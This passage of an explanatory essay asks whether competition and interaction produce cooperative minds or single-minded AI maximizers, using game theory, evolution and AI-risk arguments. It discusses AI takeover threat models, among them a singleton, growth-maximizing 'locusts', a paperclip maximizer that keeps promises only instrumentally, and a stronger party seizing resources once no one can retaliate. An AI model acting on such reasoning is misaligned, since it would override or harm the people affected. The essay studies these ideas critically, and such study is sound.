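# Do evolution, culture and interaction with other agents produce cooperative minds or single-minded maximizers?

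## The claim, its opposite and the terms they use

Philosophers, economists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what kind of mind develops through long competition and interaction with other agents. Some think a mind that develops among others of similar power ends up with many values, including kindness and fairness. Others expect a maximizer, an agent that ranks all outcomes by one measure and always picks the action it expects to score highest. Humans are the best-studied example of minds with such a history, and both sides cite them as support. Most of the recent argument concerns AI systems, but much of the evidence comes from older fields such as game theory, biology and anthropology.

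Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, gave the fullest recent statement of the optimistic view in a talk at the Post-AGI workshop in San Diego on 3 December 2025. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a machine that can do the intellectual work people do.) He compared two futures. In one, a single system outgrows all the others and becomes a singleton, an agent that no rival can check, so everything depends on whatever goals it has. In the other, perhaps trillions of systems compete and none can dominate. Many writers fear the second future too, because they expect competition to eliminate every value that does not help its owner win. Millidge doubts this, mainly because evolutionary competition produced humans and the values we hold.

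Humans evolved through this sort of contest. Natural selection makes inherited traits more common when they lead their bearers to leave more surviving offspring. Yet humans love their friends, which is hard to explain if harsh selection eliminates all values. Millidge argues that cooperation is itself a strong way to compete, because people who band together beat people who fight alone. A group also has to deal with members who take without giving, and he thinks many of our emotions help with this. In his account, anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy leads them to resist gaps in power large enough to let one member ignore everyone else.

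Millidge uses culture to explain how drives like these develop into justice and duty. In cultural evolution, a population's norms and skills change as people copy some people, rules and groups more than others. This can happen much faster than genetic change, and a norm can spread without its bearers having more children. Millidge says each generation restates the rules that sustained cooperation in more abstract terms, until people are teaching moral philosophy such as Kant's. The resulting values are rules of thumb that summarize the game theory. A flat ban on stealing, for example, saves people from having to work out whether each theft would benefit them. He thinks a society of AI systems might invent similar rules under certain conditions, including roughly equal power.

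Millidge's talk presented no model or data, and its best evidence is the human case. That case shows that competition *can* produce such values, but not how often, since we have no sample of other species at our level to count. Millidge also points to plankton, which have stayed very diverse despite intense competition in a nearly uniform ocean. But diversity is not evidence of kindness, and he grants that plankton presumably have no values.

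Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, can accept most of this history and still reject the conclusion. Kindness helped our ancestors win allies and so raise more children, but a solid record of honest dealing or a mind that others can read could have done the same. Humans arrived at kindness because of the details of their ancestry and brains, and a mind with a different history and architecture would probably arrive at something else. On this view, human kindness was an accident, though a lucky one from our standpoint.

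In a related dispute, *Varieties of Doom*, a long essay on the ways AI could go badly, is more hopeful about human traits. One reader summarises it as arguing that most human behaviour is instrumentally convergent, meaning that agents with very different goals would all find it useful, and that this should be the default guess about any particular behaviour. A commenter replied that this guess leaves out by-products. Many human behaviours may be side effects of useful traits without being useful themselves, and a machine that gets the useful behaviour through a different mechanism won't get the same side effects. Care for people who can never repay it seems a plausible example, and if it is a side effect, such a machine would not have it.

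The other pessimistic view starts from competition, as Millidge does. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Joe Carlsmith and the economist Robin Hanson have each explored the possibility that long competition favours pure growth. An agent that devotes resources to music, leisure or looking after the weak has less left for acquiring more resources and multiplying. After enough rounds of competition, the lineages that skip these activities outnumber the others, leaving growth maximizers, agents that seek only to acquire resources and multiply. Carlsmith calls the extreme version "locusts". The same reasoning applies to eccentric goals. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an older forum post, argues that an AI that stopped making paperclips would get better at existing than rivals that kept making them, and would in time displace them. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*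 (2026) uses the same kind of argument to reach a more hopeful conclusion, that selection favours the pursuit of intelligence itself over both human morality and paperclips.

The two pessimistic arguments predict different things. Soares and Yudkowsky expect that a powerful AI could keep a goal that is worthless to us, even without competition. The growth argument requires a lot of competition, sustained for a very long time. It shares Millidge's premise that selection shapes what agents want. They differ on whether caring for others gives an agent a net advantage, or whether a less caring agent could get the same benefits while giving up less.

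### Maximizers and paperclips

The standard imagined example is the paperclip maximizer, a very capable agent whose only measure is worthless to humans. As Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer* (2025), defines it, the agent outputs whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. Written out, it chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid a\,]$$

where $a$ ranges over the available actions, $\mathbb{E}$ is the agent's expectation, and $U$, its utility function, adds up the number of seconds that each paperclip lasts over the lifetime of the universe. The agent may have limited knowledge and limited computing power. All the definition requires is that between two actions it has evaluated, it prefers the one with more expected paperclips.

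A paperclip maximizer won't rewrite itself to want something else, because a version of itself with other goals would make fewer paperclips. It will want matter, energy and scientific knowledge. It values these *instrumentally*, for what they bring, and paperclips *intrinsically*, for their own sake. Most people value money instrumentally and their children intrinsically. If the maximizer were surrounded by stronger parties, it might also value a good reputation and keep every promise it made to them, as long as the reputation helped it make paperclips.

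The example uses paperclips because they carry no emotional charge and nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer. Many readers took the story to be about a factory AI that someone carelessly told to make paperclips. According to a historical note in another version of *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky has since said he meant a different failure, in which people try to give the AI some other goal but it ends up with a different one. On that reading, the example bears directly on this report's question, which is what kind of mind a shaping process produces.

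The example relies on the orthogonality thesis. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines it as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal; a stronger form adds that such an agent is no harder to build than the goal is to compute. Both forms are about which minds are possible, not which minds a given history would tend to produce. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes Bostrom, whose paper introduced the term, as writing that a member of an intelligent social species might have motivations related to cooperation. So someone can fully accept the thesis and still agree with Millidge about crowded worlds.

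### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study cooperation most often through the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. In the usual version the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with your own payoff first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

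Suppose the players meet only once, which makes the game "one-shot". If the other player cooperates, defecting gets you 5 points instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting gets you 1 instead of 0. Defecting is also better if you are unsure what the other player will do. If you think they will cooperate with probability $p$, you expect $3p$ from cooperating and $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$ from defecting, which is $1 + p$ more. The same is true for the other player, so two players who care only about their own points both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. A situation in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate is called a social dilemma.

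There are two quite different ways out. One is to change the situation. If the same players will meet again and again, defecting today can cost you tomorrow, and even a selfish player may do best by cooperating. The other is to change what the players want. Imagine a player who counts each point that goes to the other as worth $w$ of her own. Against a cooperator she now gets $3 + 3w$ by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so she cooperates if $w$ is above 2/3. Against a defector she compares $5w$ with $1 + w$, and cooperates if $w$ is above 1/4. Once $w$ passes 2/3, then, she cooperates in a single meeting with a stranger, whatever she expects the stranger to do. (With these payoffs a mild fondness isn't enough.)

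Somebody who watched only the moves could not tell these two players apart. Both cooperate, and the difference appears only when defection becomes safe.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

A mechanic in a small town does honest work on her neighbours' cars. One sufficient reason is that they talk to each other and would go elsewhere if she cheated. Her honest work is cooperative behaviour because she gives up something to benefit another, whatever her reason for doing so.

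Suppose a mechanic's customer is emigrating in the morning and will never know whether she replaced his worn brake hose or only wiped it clean. If she replaces it anyway because she doesn't want him to get hurt, she has a cooperative motive, meaning that she cares about his welfare for its own sake. A mechanic without that motive could still have given years of excellent service up to this evening.

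A stream runs behind the garage, and a village downstream draws its water from it. The villagers don't know her. If she pours old oil into the stream, they will never trace it to her, and could do nothing about it if they did. They are outsiders, meaning people who are affected by a group of cooperators but cannot reward or punish its members. She may be truly devoted to her customers and still pour out the oil, because her care doesn't extend beyond the town.

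Millidge's argument is strongest on cooperative behaviour. To explain cooperative motives, he argues that agents that can't recalculate everything settle on fixed rules of thumb and come to hold them as values. He acknowledges that this might not apply to AIs with enough computing power. They might keep calculating the best moment to defect, and perhaps the answer would always be "not yet". Such AIs would still cooperate, but by his own account they would not have values in the sense that moral philosophers have in mind.

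He has less to offer on outsiders, and says he lacks good answers about what people should do. He suggests, among other things, linking human brains directly to the AI society, so that people would take part in it and no longer be outsiders. He also suggests making as many well-disposed AIs as possible, since they would have strong reasons to band together against the occasional paperclip maximizer. That coalition helps people only if most of its members already care about them, which is the point in dispute.

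### Whether it matters how many goals an agent has

The optimistic claim often contrasts having many values with having one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, draws this contrast in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI. He objects to the hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally" focused on a single narrow goal. He writes that models turn out to be far more psychologically complex and take on a wide range of humanlike motivations from pre-training, the stage at which they learn from a huge body of human writing. A commenter quotes this passage under *On the Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

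Yudkowsky objects to the word. The same commenter quotes him as saying that writers use an AI with one goal because it is easier to explain, and that an AI with two goals or a hundred would give the same results. His example is an agent that scores 2 for each paperclip, 3 for each staple and 1,000 for each giant mechanical clock. To use invented figures, if a paperclip takes a gram of metal, a staple a tenth of a gram and a clock ten tonnes, then staples earn 30 points a gram, paperclips 2 and clocks one ten-thousandth. The agent would put all its metal into staples. If each kind of object is worth less the more of it there is, the agent will spread its metal over all three. In both cases it leaves no metal for a forest or a city, unless the forest or city is useful for making the things on its list.

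Including people in a maximizer's goal may not be enough to protect them either. If it gets one point for each staple and 10 for each living person, it scores higher by making staples whenever keeping a person alive takes more than a third of a gram of material, which is enough for ten staples.

Yudkowsky says the argument requires only that none of the things the AI wants is a universe of conscious beings who enjoy their lives and care about each other. A mind that wanted only heaps of dust with a prime number of specks would see humans as monomaniacal too, since they are always busy with human things and can't be interested in dust. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for nearly any goal, so a set of complex goals gives an agent as much reason to seek it as one narrow goal does. He also expects current models to lose their psychological complexity as they lose their limitations, but the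 point about having many goals doesn't depend on that forecast.

*Varieties of Doom* estimates the probability that AI successors would have each of several traits, including consciousness, care for others and a capacity for boredom. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 0.46 for having all the traits and about 4 in 10 million for having none, which the paper takes as its estimate for the classic paperclip outcome. One commenter doubted that the traits are independent, as the multiplication requires. Another pointed out that an AI which is self-aware, learns things and coordinates well with others could still be a paperclip maximizer. I think the second objection is stronger, because any capable agent would want several of the listed traits as means to its goals.

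Yudkowsky's objection is sound against one version of the optimistic claim, that having many values in itself makes an agent safer. It does not apply to the version in which dealing with others leads an agent to value their welfare. Testing that version requires evidence about how cooperative motives form. The objection also does not affect Millidge's own worry, which is that an AI "monomaniacally focused" on paperclips and another on staplers would have little to trade. Agents who want many things can each give up what they care about less. More goals may well make bargaining easier between agents that have something to offer each other, but for an outsider with nothing to offer, it matters only whether some agent cares about them.

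## What repeated games do and do not select for

The prospect of meeting again can keep a selfish player cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, depending on how likely another meeting is and how the other player responds to defection.

### When cooperation pays

Suppose that after each round there is a probability $\delta$ of another one. (The same symbol can stand for impatience, with next round's points counting $\delta$ times as much as this round's.) One point in every round is then worth

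$$1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\delta},$$

which comes to 10 points if $\delta$ is 0.9.

Imagine that the other player uses permanent retaliation: he cooperates until you defect, and then he defects forever. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, you get $3/(1-\delta)$ by always cooperating. If you defect now, you get 5 in this round but only 1 in each later round, because the best reply to someone who always defects is to defect too. Cooperating is at least as good if

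$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $3\ge 5-4\delta$, so the chance of another round must be at least 1/2.

Tit-for-tat is milder. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the round before, so it punishes each defection only once. Because it remembers a single move, you need to compare only three plans against it. Always cooperating brings $3/(1-\delta)$, and always defecting brings the same as it did against permanent retaliation. But you can also alternate, defecting in one round and cooperating in the next to win forgiveness. That brings 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth $5/(1-\delta^2)$. Cooperating is at least as good if

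$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;\frac{5}{1-\delta^2},\quad\text{that is,}\quad 3(1+\delta)\ge 5,\quad\text{so}\quad \delta\ge\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

At $\delta=0.6$, then, permanent retaliation keeps a selfish opponent honest and tit-for-tat doesn't.

These sums apply when nobody knows which round will be the last. If both players know that a round is the last, they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

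Even a long future doesn't guarantee cooperation, since constant defection is also stable. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, worth 9 points at $\delta=0.9$, while the defectors get 10 from each other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod showed in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) that a small cluster of tit-for-tat players can still spread among defectors. Two tit-for-tat players get 30 points each when they meet. If a share $p$ of their meetings is with their own kind, they do better than the defectors when $30p+9(1-p)>10$, which only requires $p$ to be above about 5%. This tendency of like to meet like, called assortment, matters in many models of cooperation.

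### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod asked game theorists to send him computer programs so he could find out which rules do well against a variety of opponents. Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists submitted fourteen programs to his first tournament. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. Axelrod ran the tournament five times to get more stable scores. In a 200-round game, two players who always cooperate get 600 points each, and two who always defect get 200 each.

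Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, which won with an average score of 504. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that were never the first to defect, at least until the last few moves. They averaged between 472 and 504, while the best of the others averaged 401. Axelrod then published the results and invited new entries. Sixty-two arrived from six countries, many of them attempts to improve on tit-for-tat, but tit-for-tat won again.

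Tit-for-tat did this without outscoring any opponent in their individual games. It never defects more often than its opponent, so at best it ties. One entry, JOSS, copied tit-for-tat but defected unprovoked about one time in ten. In one game between the two, JOSS's first unprovoked defection set off a chain of retaliation, and its second locked both sides into defecting for the rest of the game. JOSS won 241 to 236, but both scores were very low. Tit-for-tat came first overall because it scored close to 600 points with so many other partners.

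### Why tit-for-tat is not simply the best strategy

Axelrod proved that if the future matters enough, no strategy is best against every opponent, although popular accounts often conclude that tit-for-tat is. A player should defect from the start against someone who always defects, but should never defect against someone who responds to any defection by defecting forever, so no single first move is right against both.

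He also found three programs that would have won his first tournament if anyone had entered them. One was the sample program he had sent to contestants to show the format. It defects only after the other player defects twice in a row. Another was a version of the entry DOWNING with a more hopeful starting assumption, which would have won by a large margin. The actual entry came tenth because it assumed at the start that other players would not respond to its behaviour.

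The mix of opponents can completely change how strategies rank. The textbook *Think Complexity* describes a contest of six-round games between a player who always cooperates, one who always defects and one who plays tit-for-tat. The defector averages 3.33 points a round, tit-for-tat 1.9 and the cooperator 1.5. When the book's simulation starts with 100 constant defectors and lets strategies mutate and compete, the average score climbs from 1 to nearly 3, falls below 2 and then fluctuates around a long-run mean of about 2.5. Cooperation becomes common but is never secure, because nicer strategies invade the defectors, the population becomes too trusting, and defectors return.

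Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy, meaning one that never randomizes, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated game once future rounds matter enough, because some mix of rare newcomers can always spread. Suppose everyone plays tit-for-tat and a few players start forgiving single defections. As long as nobody defects, both types score the same, so the forgiving type can become more common by luck. Then a third type arrives that opens with a defection and plays tit-for-tat afterwards. Against it, a tit-for-tat player falls into alternating retaliation and gets 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, worth about 23.7 points at $\delta=0.9$. The forgiving player gets 0 and then 3 forever, worth 27. The forgiving type now spreads because it scores higher, but anyone who defects every second round can exploit a population of forgiving players.

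If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points each instead of 3, until another accident either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting. Generous tit-for-tat escapes this cycle by sometimes cooperating after a defection. Under win-stay lose-shift, a player repeats her last move if it earned 3 or 5 and switches if it earned 0 or 1. After an accidental defection, the victim therefore switches to defecting and the culprit defects again. Both earn 1, so both switch, and they are cooperating again two rounds after the accident.

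Win-stay lose-shift has a weakness of its own. Against a constant defector it cooperates every second round, so with these payoffs the defector averages $(5+1)/2=3$, as much as he would get from mutual cooperation. It also exploits players who never retaliate. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, it can outperform tit-for-tat partly by exploiting unconditional cooperators. If a win-stay lose-shift player defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, she gets 5 and so defects again. A strategy can therefore be very good at sustaining cooperation among players who can retaliate and still exploit those who can't.

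### Unequal bargains and extortion

Mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes players can sustain when they have a long future together. *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* (Hübner, Staab and colleagues, 2024) states the folk theorem, under which players can sustain any individually rational outcome if $\delta$ is close enough to 1. An outcome is individually rational if each player gets at least what she could secure on her own, which is 1 point a round here.

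That leaves room for lopsided agreements, even between players who have the same possible payoffs and equal power to punish. Suppose Ann and Bob agree that both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds Ann defects and Bob cooperates. If either breaks the pattern, both defect forever. Ann averages about 4 points a round and Bob about 1.5. At $\delta=0.9$, just before a round in which he would get 0, Bob expects 14.2 points from following the pattern and 10 from defecting. Just before a round of mutual cooperation, he expects 15.8 from following it and 14 from defecting. He therefore does best to follow the pattern in every round.

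William Press, a computational scientist, and the physicist Freeman Dyson found that one player can force such a result without any agreement. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described what they called zero-determinant strategies, which fix a straight-line relation between the two players' long-run scores whatever the opponent does. Some of these are extortionate. Call a player's points above 1 her surplus, and suppose Ann wants an average surplus three times as large as Bob's. She can get it by looking only at the last round:

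| Last round | Points (Ann, Bob) | Ann's surplus minus 3 × Bob's | Chance that Ann cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 22/26 |
| Only Ann cooperated | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 13/26 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

If Ann's last move counts as 1 when she cooperated and 0 when she defected, then in every row her chance of cooperating next differs from that number by 1/26 of the figure in the third column. Over a long game, the share of rounds in which she cooperates settles down, so these differences must average zero. The figures in the third column must then average zero too, which means Ann's average surplus is three times Bob's.

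If Bob always cooperates, he gets about 1.91 points a round and Ann gets 3.73, more than she would get from mutual cooperation. If he always defects, both end up with 1. If Bob only adjusts his behaviour to raise his own score, he will drift towards full cooperation and stay exploited. In an essay for Inference (2021), Press adds that a Bob who realises what is going on can instead hold both of them at 1 until Ann offers better terms, though this fails if Ann has set her strategy once and no longer revises it. When two extortioners meet, each demands a multiple of the other's surplus, so neither gets any.

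This last fact limits extortion in a population, where a successful type soon has to deal with its own kind. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze found in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) that such strategies don't last. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund concluded in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) that extortion can't be the final outcome of evolution, although it can help cooperation get started. But they also found that its prospects improve significantly when the two players come from separate populations, as when a host species exploits the organisms living inside it. Extortioners then never have to face each other. So the limit on extortion applies within a group, and much less to dealings between groups.

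Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied what replaces extortionate strategies. They used a game in which a player can give up 1 point to give the other 3, so each gains 2 when both cooperate. They call a strategy generous if it cooperates fully with a cooperative partner but accepts a larger loss than the partner does when the partner defects. They simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players who began with extortionate strategies and could copy others who scored well. When players could use only zero-determinant strategies, the populations moved from extortion to generosity. When players could use any strategy that depends only on the previous round, populations spent more than 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than chance would predict.

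There is a limit on how generous a player can be. For a generous strategy in this family to hold its ground in a population of $N$, a defecting partner must lose at least

$$\frac{N+1}{2N-1}$$

times as much as the generous player loses. (Stewart and Plotkin derived this for weak selection, where differences in score have only a small effect on whom people copy.) In a large population the fraction is close to one half. A defector may then come out ahead of each generous player he meets, but he gets less than 2 from them, while they get 2 from one another.

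With only two players the fraction is 1, and no generous strategy passes. In the simulations, extortioners were also common in very small populations. When there are few competitors, lowering a rival's payoff helps you almost as much as raising your own. This weakens the case that rivalry produces generosity, because a contest among a handful of great powers is more like the small population than the large one.

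Extortion sometimes succeeds in practice. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long and people knew that their opponent was a computer, the extortionate program outscored the generous one, and more than half of the extortionate players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. People presumably saw little point in punishing a machine. This doesn't contradict the population results, because the programs didn't have to compete with copies of themselves, but it fairly illustrates what an unyielding party can extract from flexible ones.

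### Players of unequal power

Axelrod's analysis assumes that neither player can eliminate the other or leave the game. This is a large part of what it means to be on an even footing, where no party can defeat or ignore the others without unacceptable losses, whether the others act separately or as a coalition. The optimistic argument about minds that grow up among equals depends on this condition.

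Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, worked this out for a game in which $n$ players put money into a common pot. In each round player $i$ receives an income $e_i$ and decides how much of it to contribute. The game multiplies her contribution by her productivity $r_i$, which lies between 1 and $n$, and divides the pot equally among everyone. Each unit she contributes brings her back only $r_i/n$, so in a single round she does best to keep everything. In the repeated game, full cooperation is possible if and only if every player with an income satisfies

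$$\frac{\delta}{n}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j e_j\;\ge\;\left(1-\frac{r_i}{n}\right)e_i.$$

A player who keeps her money gains now but stands to lose next round if the others stop contributing. For a rich player among poor ones, the immediate gain is large and the possible loss is small.

Hauser and colleagues also ran five versions of a two-player game online. Putting their figures into the condition gives the smallest $\delta$ at which two selfish players could sustain full cooperation:

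| Version | Incomes | Productivities | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Unequal incomes | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivities | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 |
| More productive player richer | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 |
| More productive player poorer | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | None |

Some inequality can therefore help if one player makes better use of money. Giving her more of it leaves the other player with less to gain by holding back and more to lose if she stops contributing. But too much inequality always destroys cooperation. With equal productivities of 1.6, a player who receives more than four-fifths of the total income has no selfish reason to contribute, however long the game lasts. Hilbe told Nautilus that the harm from too much inequality was the team's most robust result.

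The results matched the theory on the main points. Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people, paired them and had them play at least 20 rounds. Of the five versions of the game, the one in which the more productive player was richer produced the largest gains, and most of the richer players in it gave the same fraction of their income as their partners did. When the more productive player was poorer, cooperation quickly broke down. The richer players often gave only the same amount as their partners, which was a much smaller fraction of their income.

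Hübner and colleagues extended the analysis to larger groups. As a group grows with productivities held fixed, the division of income that best protects cooperation gets closer to equal. The division that produces the most wealth is more unequal, and can leave the least productive member with no income. In one simulation with productivities of 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1, the group earned most when the incomes were 0.65, 0.35 and 0. The third member still received a third of the pot, but only because the rules split it equally. She had no income to withhold, so she could not have enforced that share herself.

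Even this inequality is fairly gentle, because a rich player can keep her own money but can't take anyone else's. Suppose instead that the stronger of two parties can seize what they share. To put invented numbers on it, a resource yields 5 points a round, of which the stronger party gets 3 and the weaker 2, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Sharing is worth $3/(1-0.9)=30$ to the stronger party. Seizing the resource brings 5 a round, worth 50, less the cost $c$ of the fight. If she cares only about her own points, peace holds only if

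$$50-c<30,\quad\text{that is,}\quad c>20.$$

Patience strengthens the incentive to seize the resource. The gain from seizure before costs is $2/(1-\delta)$, which is 4 points at $\delta=0.5$, 20 at 0.9 and 200 at 0.99. In the ordinary repeated game, a patient player cooperates because retaliation would last a long time. After a successful seizure, nobody is left to retaliate, and a patient player enjoys the whole resource for longer.

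The weaker party could try to avoid an attack by taking less. If he keeps $x$ points a round, seizing them would bring the stronger party a total of $10x$, so he is safe only while $x$ is below $c/10$. When a fight would cost her 5 points, he can keep less than half a point a round, and when it would cost her nothing, he can keep nothing. He has more leverage if allies would defend him or if the resource yields less without his work. If it would yield only 3 without him, she has no reason to attack. These protections also have to last. If both sides know that the cost of fighting will soon drop from 25 to 5, the stronger party can share until it drops and then attack.

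### What the models leave out

All these results concern behaviour. Axelrod says that his players need not be rational or even conscious. He applies the theory to bacteria, and to soldiers in the trenches of the First World War, who held their fire as long as the other side did, without needing to be friends. Tit-for-tat earns the same score whether the player follows it from calculation, habit or affection. Stewart and Plotkin likewise use "generous" to describe a relation between two scores, so someone could play that way purely to get rich.

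Concern for others does have a place in these models, but only as an ingredient that the modeller puts in at the start. As Axelrod notes, the payoffs already include whatever regard each player has for the other. In the seizure example, suppose the stronger party counts each of the weaker party's points as worth $w$ of her own. Sharing is now worth $30+20w$ to her, and peace holds if

$$c+20w>20.$$

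A fight that takes away 10 points deters her if $w$ is above 1/2. If the fight takes away no points, she is deterred only if she values his points more than her own.

Repeated games count only the players' payoffs, so they can favor cooperation that harms outsiders. Axelrod's example is two companies that cooperate to keep prices high. Each recognizes the other's restraint and reciprocates, and their customers pay more. Axelrod suggests using the theory in reverse to break up such arrangements.

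Selection favours real concern for others over good calculation only if the concern brings an advantage that calculation can't, for instance because potential partners can tell the difference before they decide whom to deal with.

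## When selection favours motives rather than calculation

Economists can model how concern for others might arise instead of assuming it. Each player in their models has a utility function that describes what she wants, and she picks the action that serves it best. Her payoff, which stands for money or surviving children, determines how common her type becomes. Selection acts only on payoffs, so giving food to neighbours counts as a loss even for a player who enjoys it. The modeller adds a few players with one utility function to a population with another and works out which type gets the higher payoff. All the players are maximizers, and economists use the models to study what they end up maximizing.

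The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered this method in 1992. A player who wants only the payoffs that selection acts on can earn less than one who also wants other things, because other people react to what they think she wants. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, mention ultimatum bargaining, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who wants only money will accept one dollar out of ten. But if the proposer knows that a responder hates unfair splits and would refuse one, he offers more, and she ends up richer.

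### Motives that others can see

Suppose two shops sell similar goods, and each sells 6 units, minus its own price, plus its rival's price. If both owners want only profit, each charges 6, sells 6 units and earns 36. Now let one owner count each point of her rival's profit as worth 0.2 of her own, and let him know it. She charges more, because a high price sends customers his way, and he can then charge more too. Their prices settle at 6.86 and 6.43. She earns 38.2, so in a population of selfish owners her type spreads. (He earns 41.3, and the customers pay for all of it.)

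Kindness raises profits here because the rival responds to a higher price by raising its own. When two farmers sell grain in the same market, kindness lowers a farmer's profit and spite raises it. If the market price is 6 minus the total number of units they bring, two selfish farmers bring 2 units each and earn 4 each. If one farmer gives the other's profit the same weight of 0.2, and the other knows it, the kind farmer brings 1.71 units, his rival brings 2.14, and the kind farmer earns only 3.67. A spiteful farmer, who gives his rival's profit a weight of *minus* 0.2, brings 2.25 units. His rival then brings only 1.88, and the spiteful farmer earns 4.22.

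Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's view of her own payoffs, some amount of distortion benefits her. The distortion will therefore not die out under any process in which types with higher payoffs grow faster. A slight bias directly lowers a player's payoff very little, because she stays close to her best action, but the change in other people's behaviour can raise it by much more. In the example of the shops, the kind owner would lose only 0.36 if her rival kept his price at 6, but she gains 2.2 when he responds.

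This is strong evidence against the idea that selection must produce pure payoff-seekers, but much weaker evidence that selection favours kindness, because the same mechanism rewards spite in the farmers' market. Which motive spreads depends on whether others respond to it by treating you better.

The economist Robert Frank asked in 1987 whether a selfish person would choose to have a conscience if other people could detect it. An honest woman gives up chances to cheat, but people who can recognise her honesty will pick her for ventures that depend on trust. But detection takes effort, so some cheats can persist. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose honest players can give up half a point to find an honest partner. Those who check get 2.5, while the cheats have only each other and get 1. If a share $h$ of the population is honest, an honest player who skips the check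 averages $3h$, which is more than 2.5 once $h$ passes five-sixths. Honest people then stop checking, cheats do better, averaging $1+4h$, and cheating spreads again. The population hovers around five-sixths honest. Frank's own model also ends in a mixture of the two types.

### Motives that others cannot see

If the rival shopkeeper doesn't know that the other owner cares about him, he keeps charging 6, as he would against anyone. She charges 6.6 and earns 35.64 instead of 36. A hidden motive affects only its owner's behaviour, so any departure from payoff-seeking can only lower her earnings. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed this in 2007 for a broad class of games. *Learning to cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2016) summarises the literature as finding that concern for others can be stable when players see each other's utility functions before they act, and that otherwise selection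 leads to players who want only the payoffs that selection acts on.

Real motives are usually partly visible to others. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel also showed that payoff-seeking need not win when players observe one another's preferences imperfectly. Slight visibility may therefore be enough for other motives to survive selection, though how much is needed depends on the game.

The result about hidden motives also assumes that players meet at random. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, dropped that assumption and got a different answer.

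### Homo moralis

Let $\pi(x,y)$ be the payoff to someone who does $x$ when the other person does $y$. A player of the type Alger and Weibull call *homo moralis* has the utility function

$$u(x,y)=(1-k)\,\pi(x,y)+k\,\pi(x,x).$$

The first term is her actual payoff. The second is the payoff she would get if the other person acted as she does, so $k$ is the weight she puts on the question "what if everyone did this?" She is the selfish agent of economics textbooks when $k=0$, and when $k=1$ she follows a version of Kant's rule that people should act only as they could want everybody to act.

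Now take the gift from Stewart and Plotkin's game, which costs the giver 1 point and brings the receiver 3, so that each player gets 2 if both give. If the other player gives, her utility is

$$\text{give: }(1-k)\cdot 2+k\cdot 2=2,\qquad \text{keep: }(1-k)\cdot 3+k\cdot 0=3-3k,$$

and giving is better when $k>1/3$. If the other player keeps, it is

$$\text{give: }(1-k)\cdot(-1)+k\cdot 2=3k-1,\qquad \text{keep: }0,$$

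and giving is again better when $k>1/3$. Once $k$ passes one-third, then, she gives whatever the other player does, with no second meeting in prospect. In general the threshold is the cost of the gift divided by its benefit.

Selection sets $k$ through assortment. Alger and Weibull measure it with an index $\sigma$: the chance that a member of some type meets her own type, minus the chance that a member of the other type meets that type. For a very rare type the second chance is close to zero, so $\sigma$ is roughly how often its members meet each other. A few newcomers who do $x$ among residents who do $y$ therefore average

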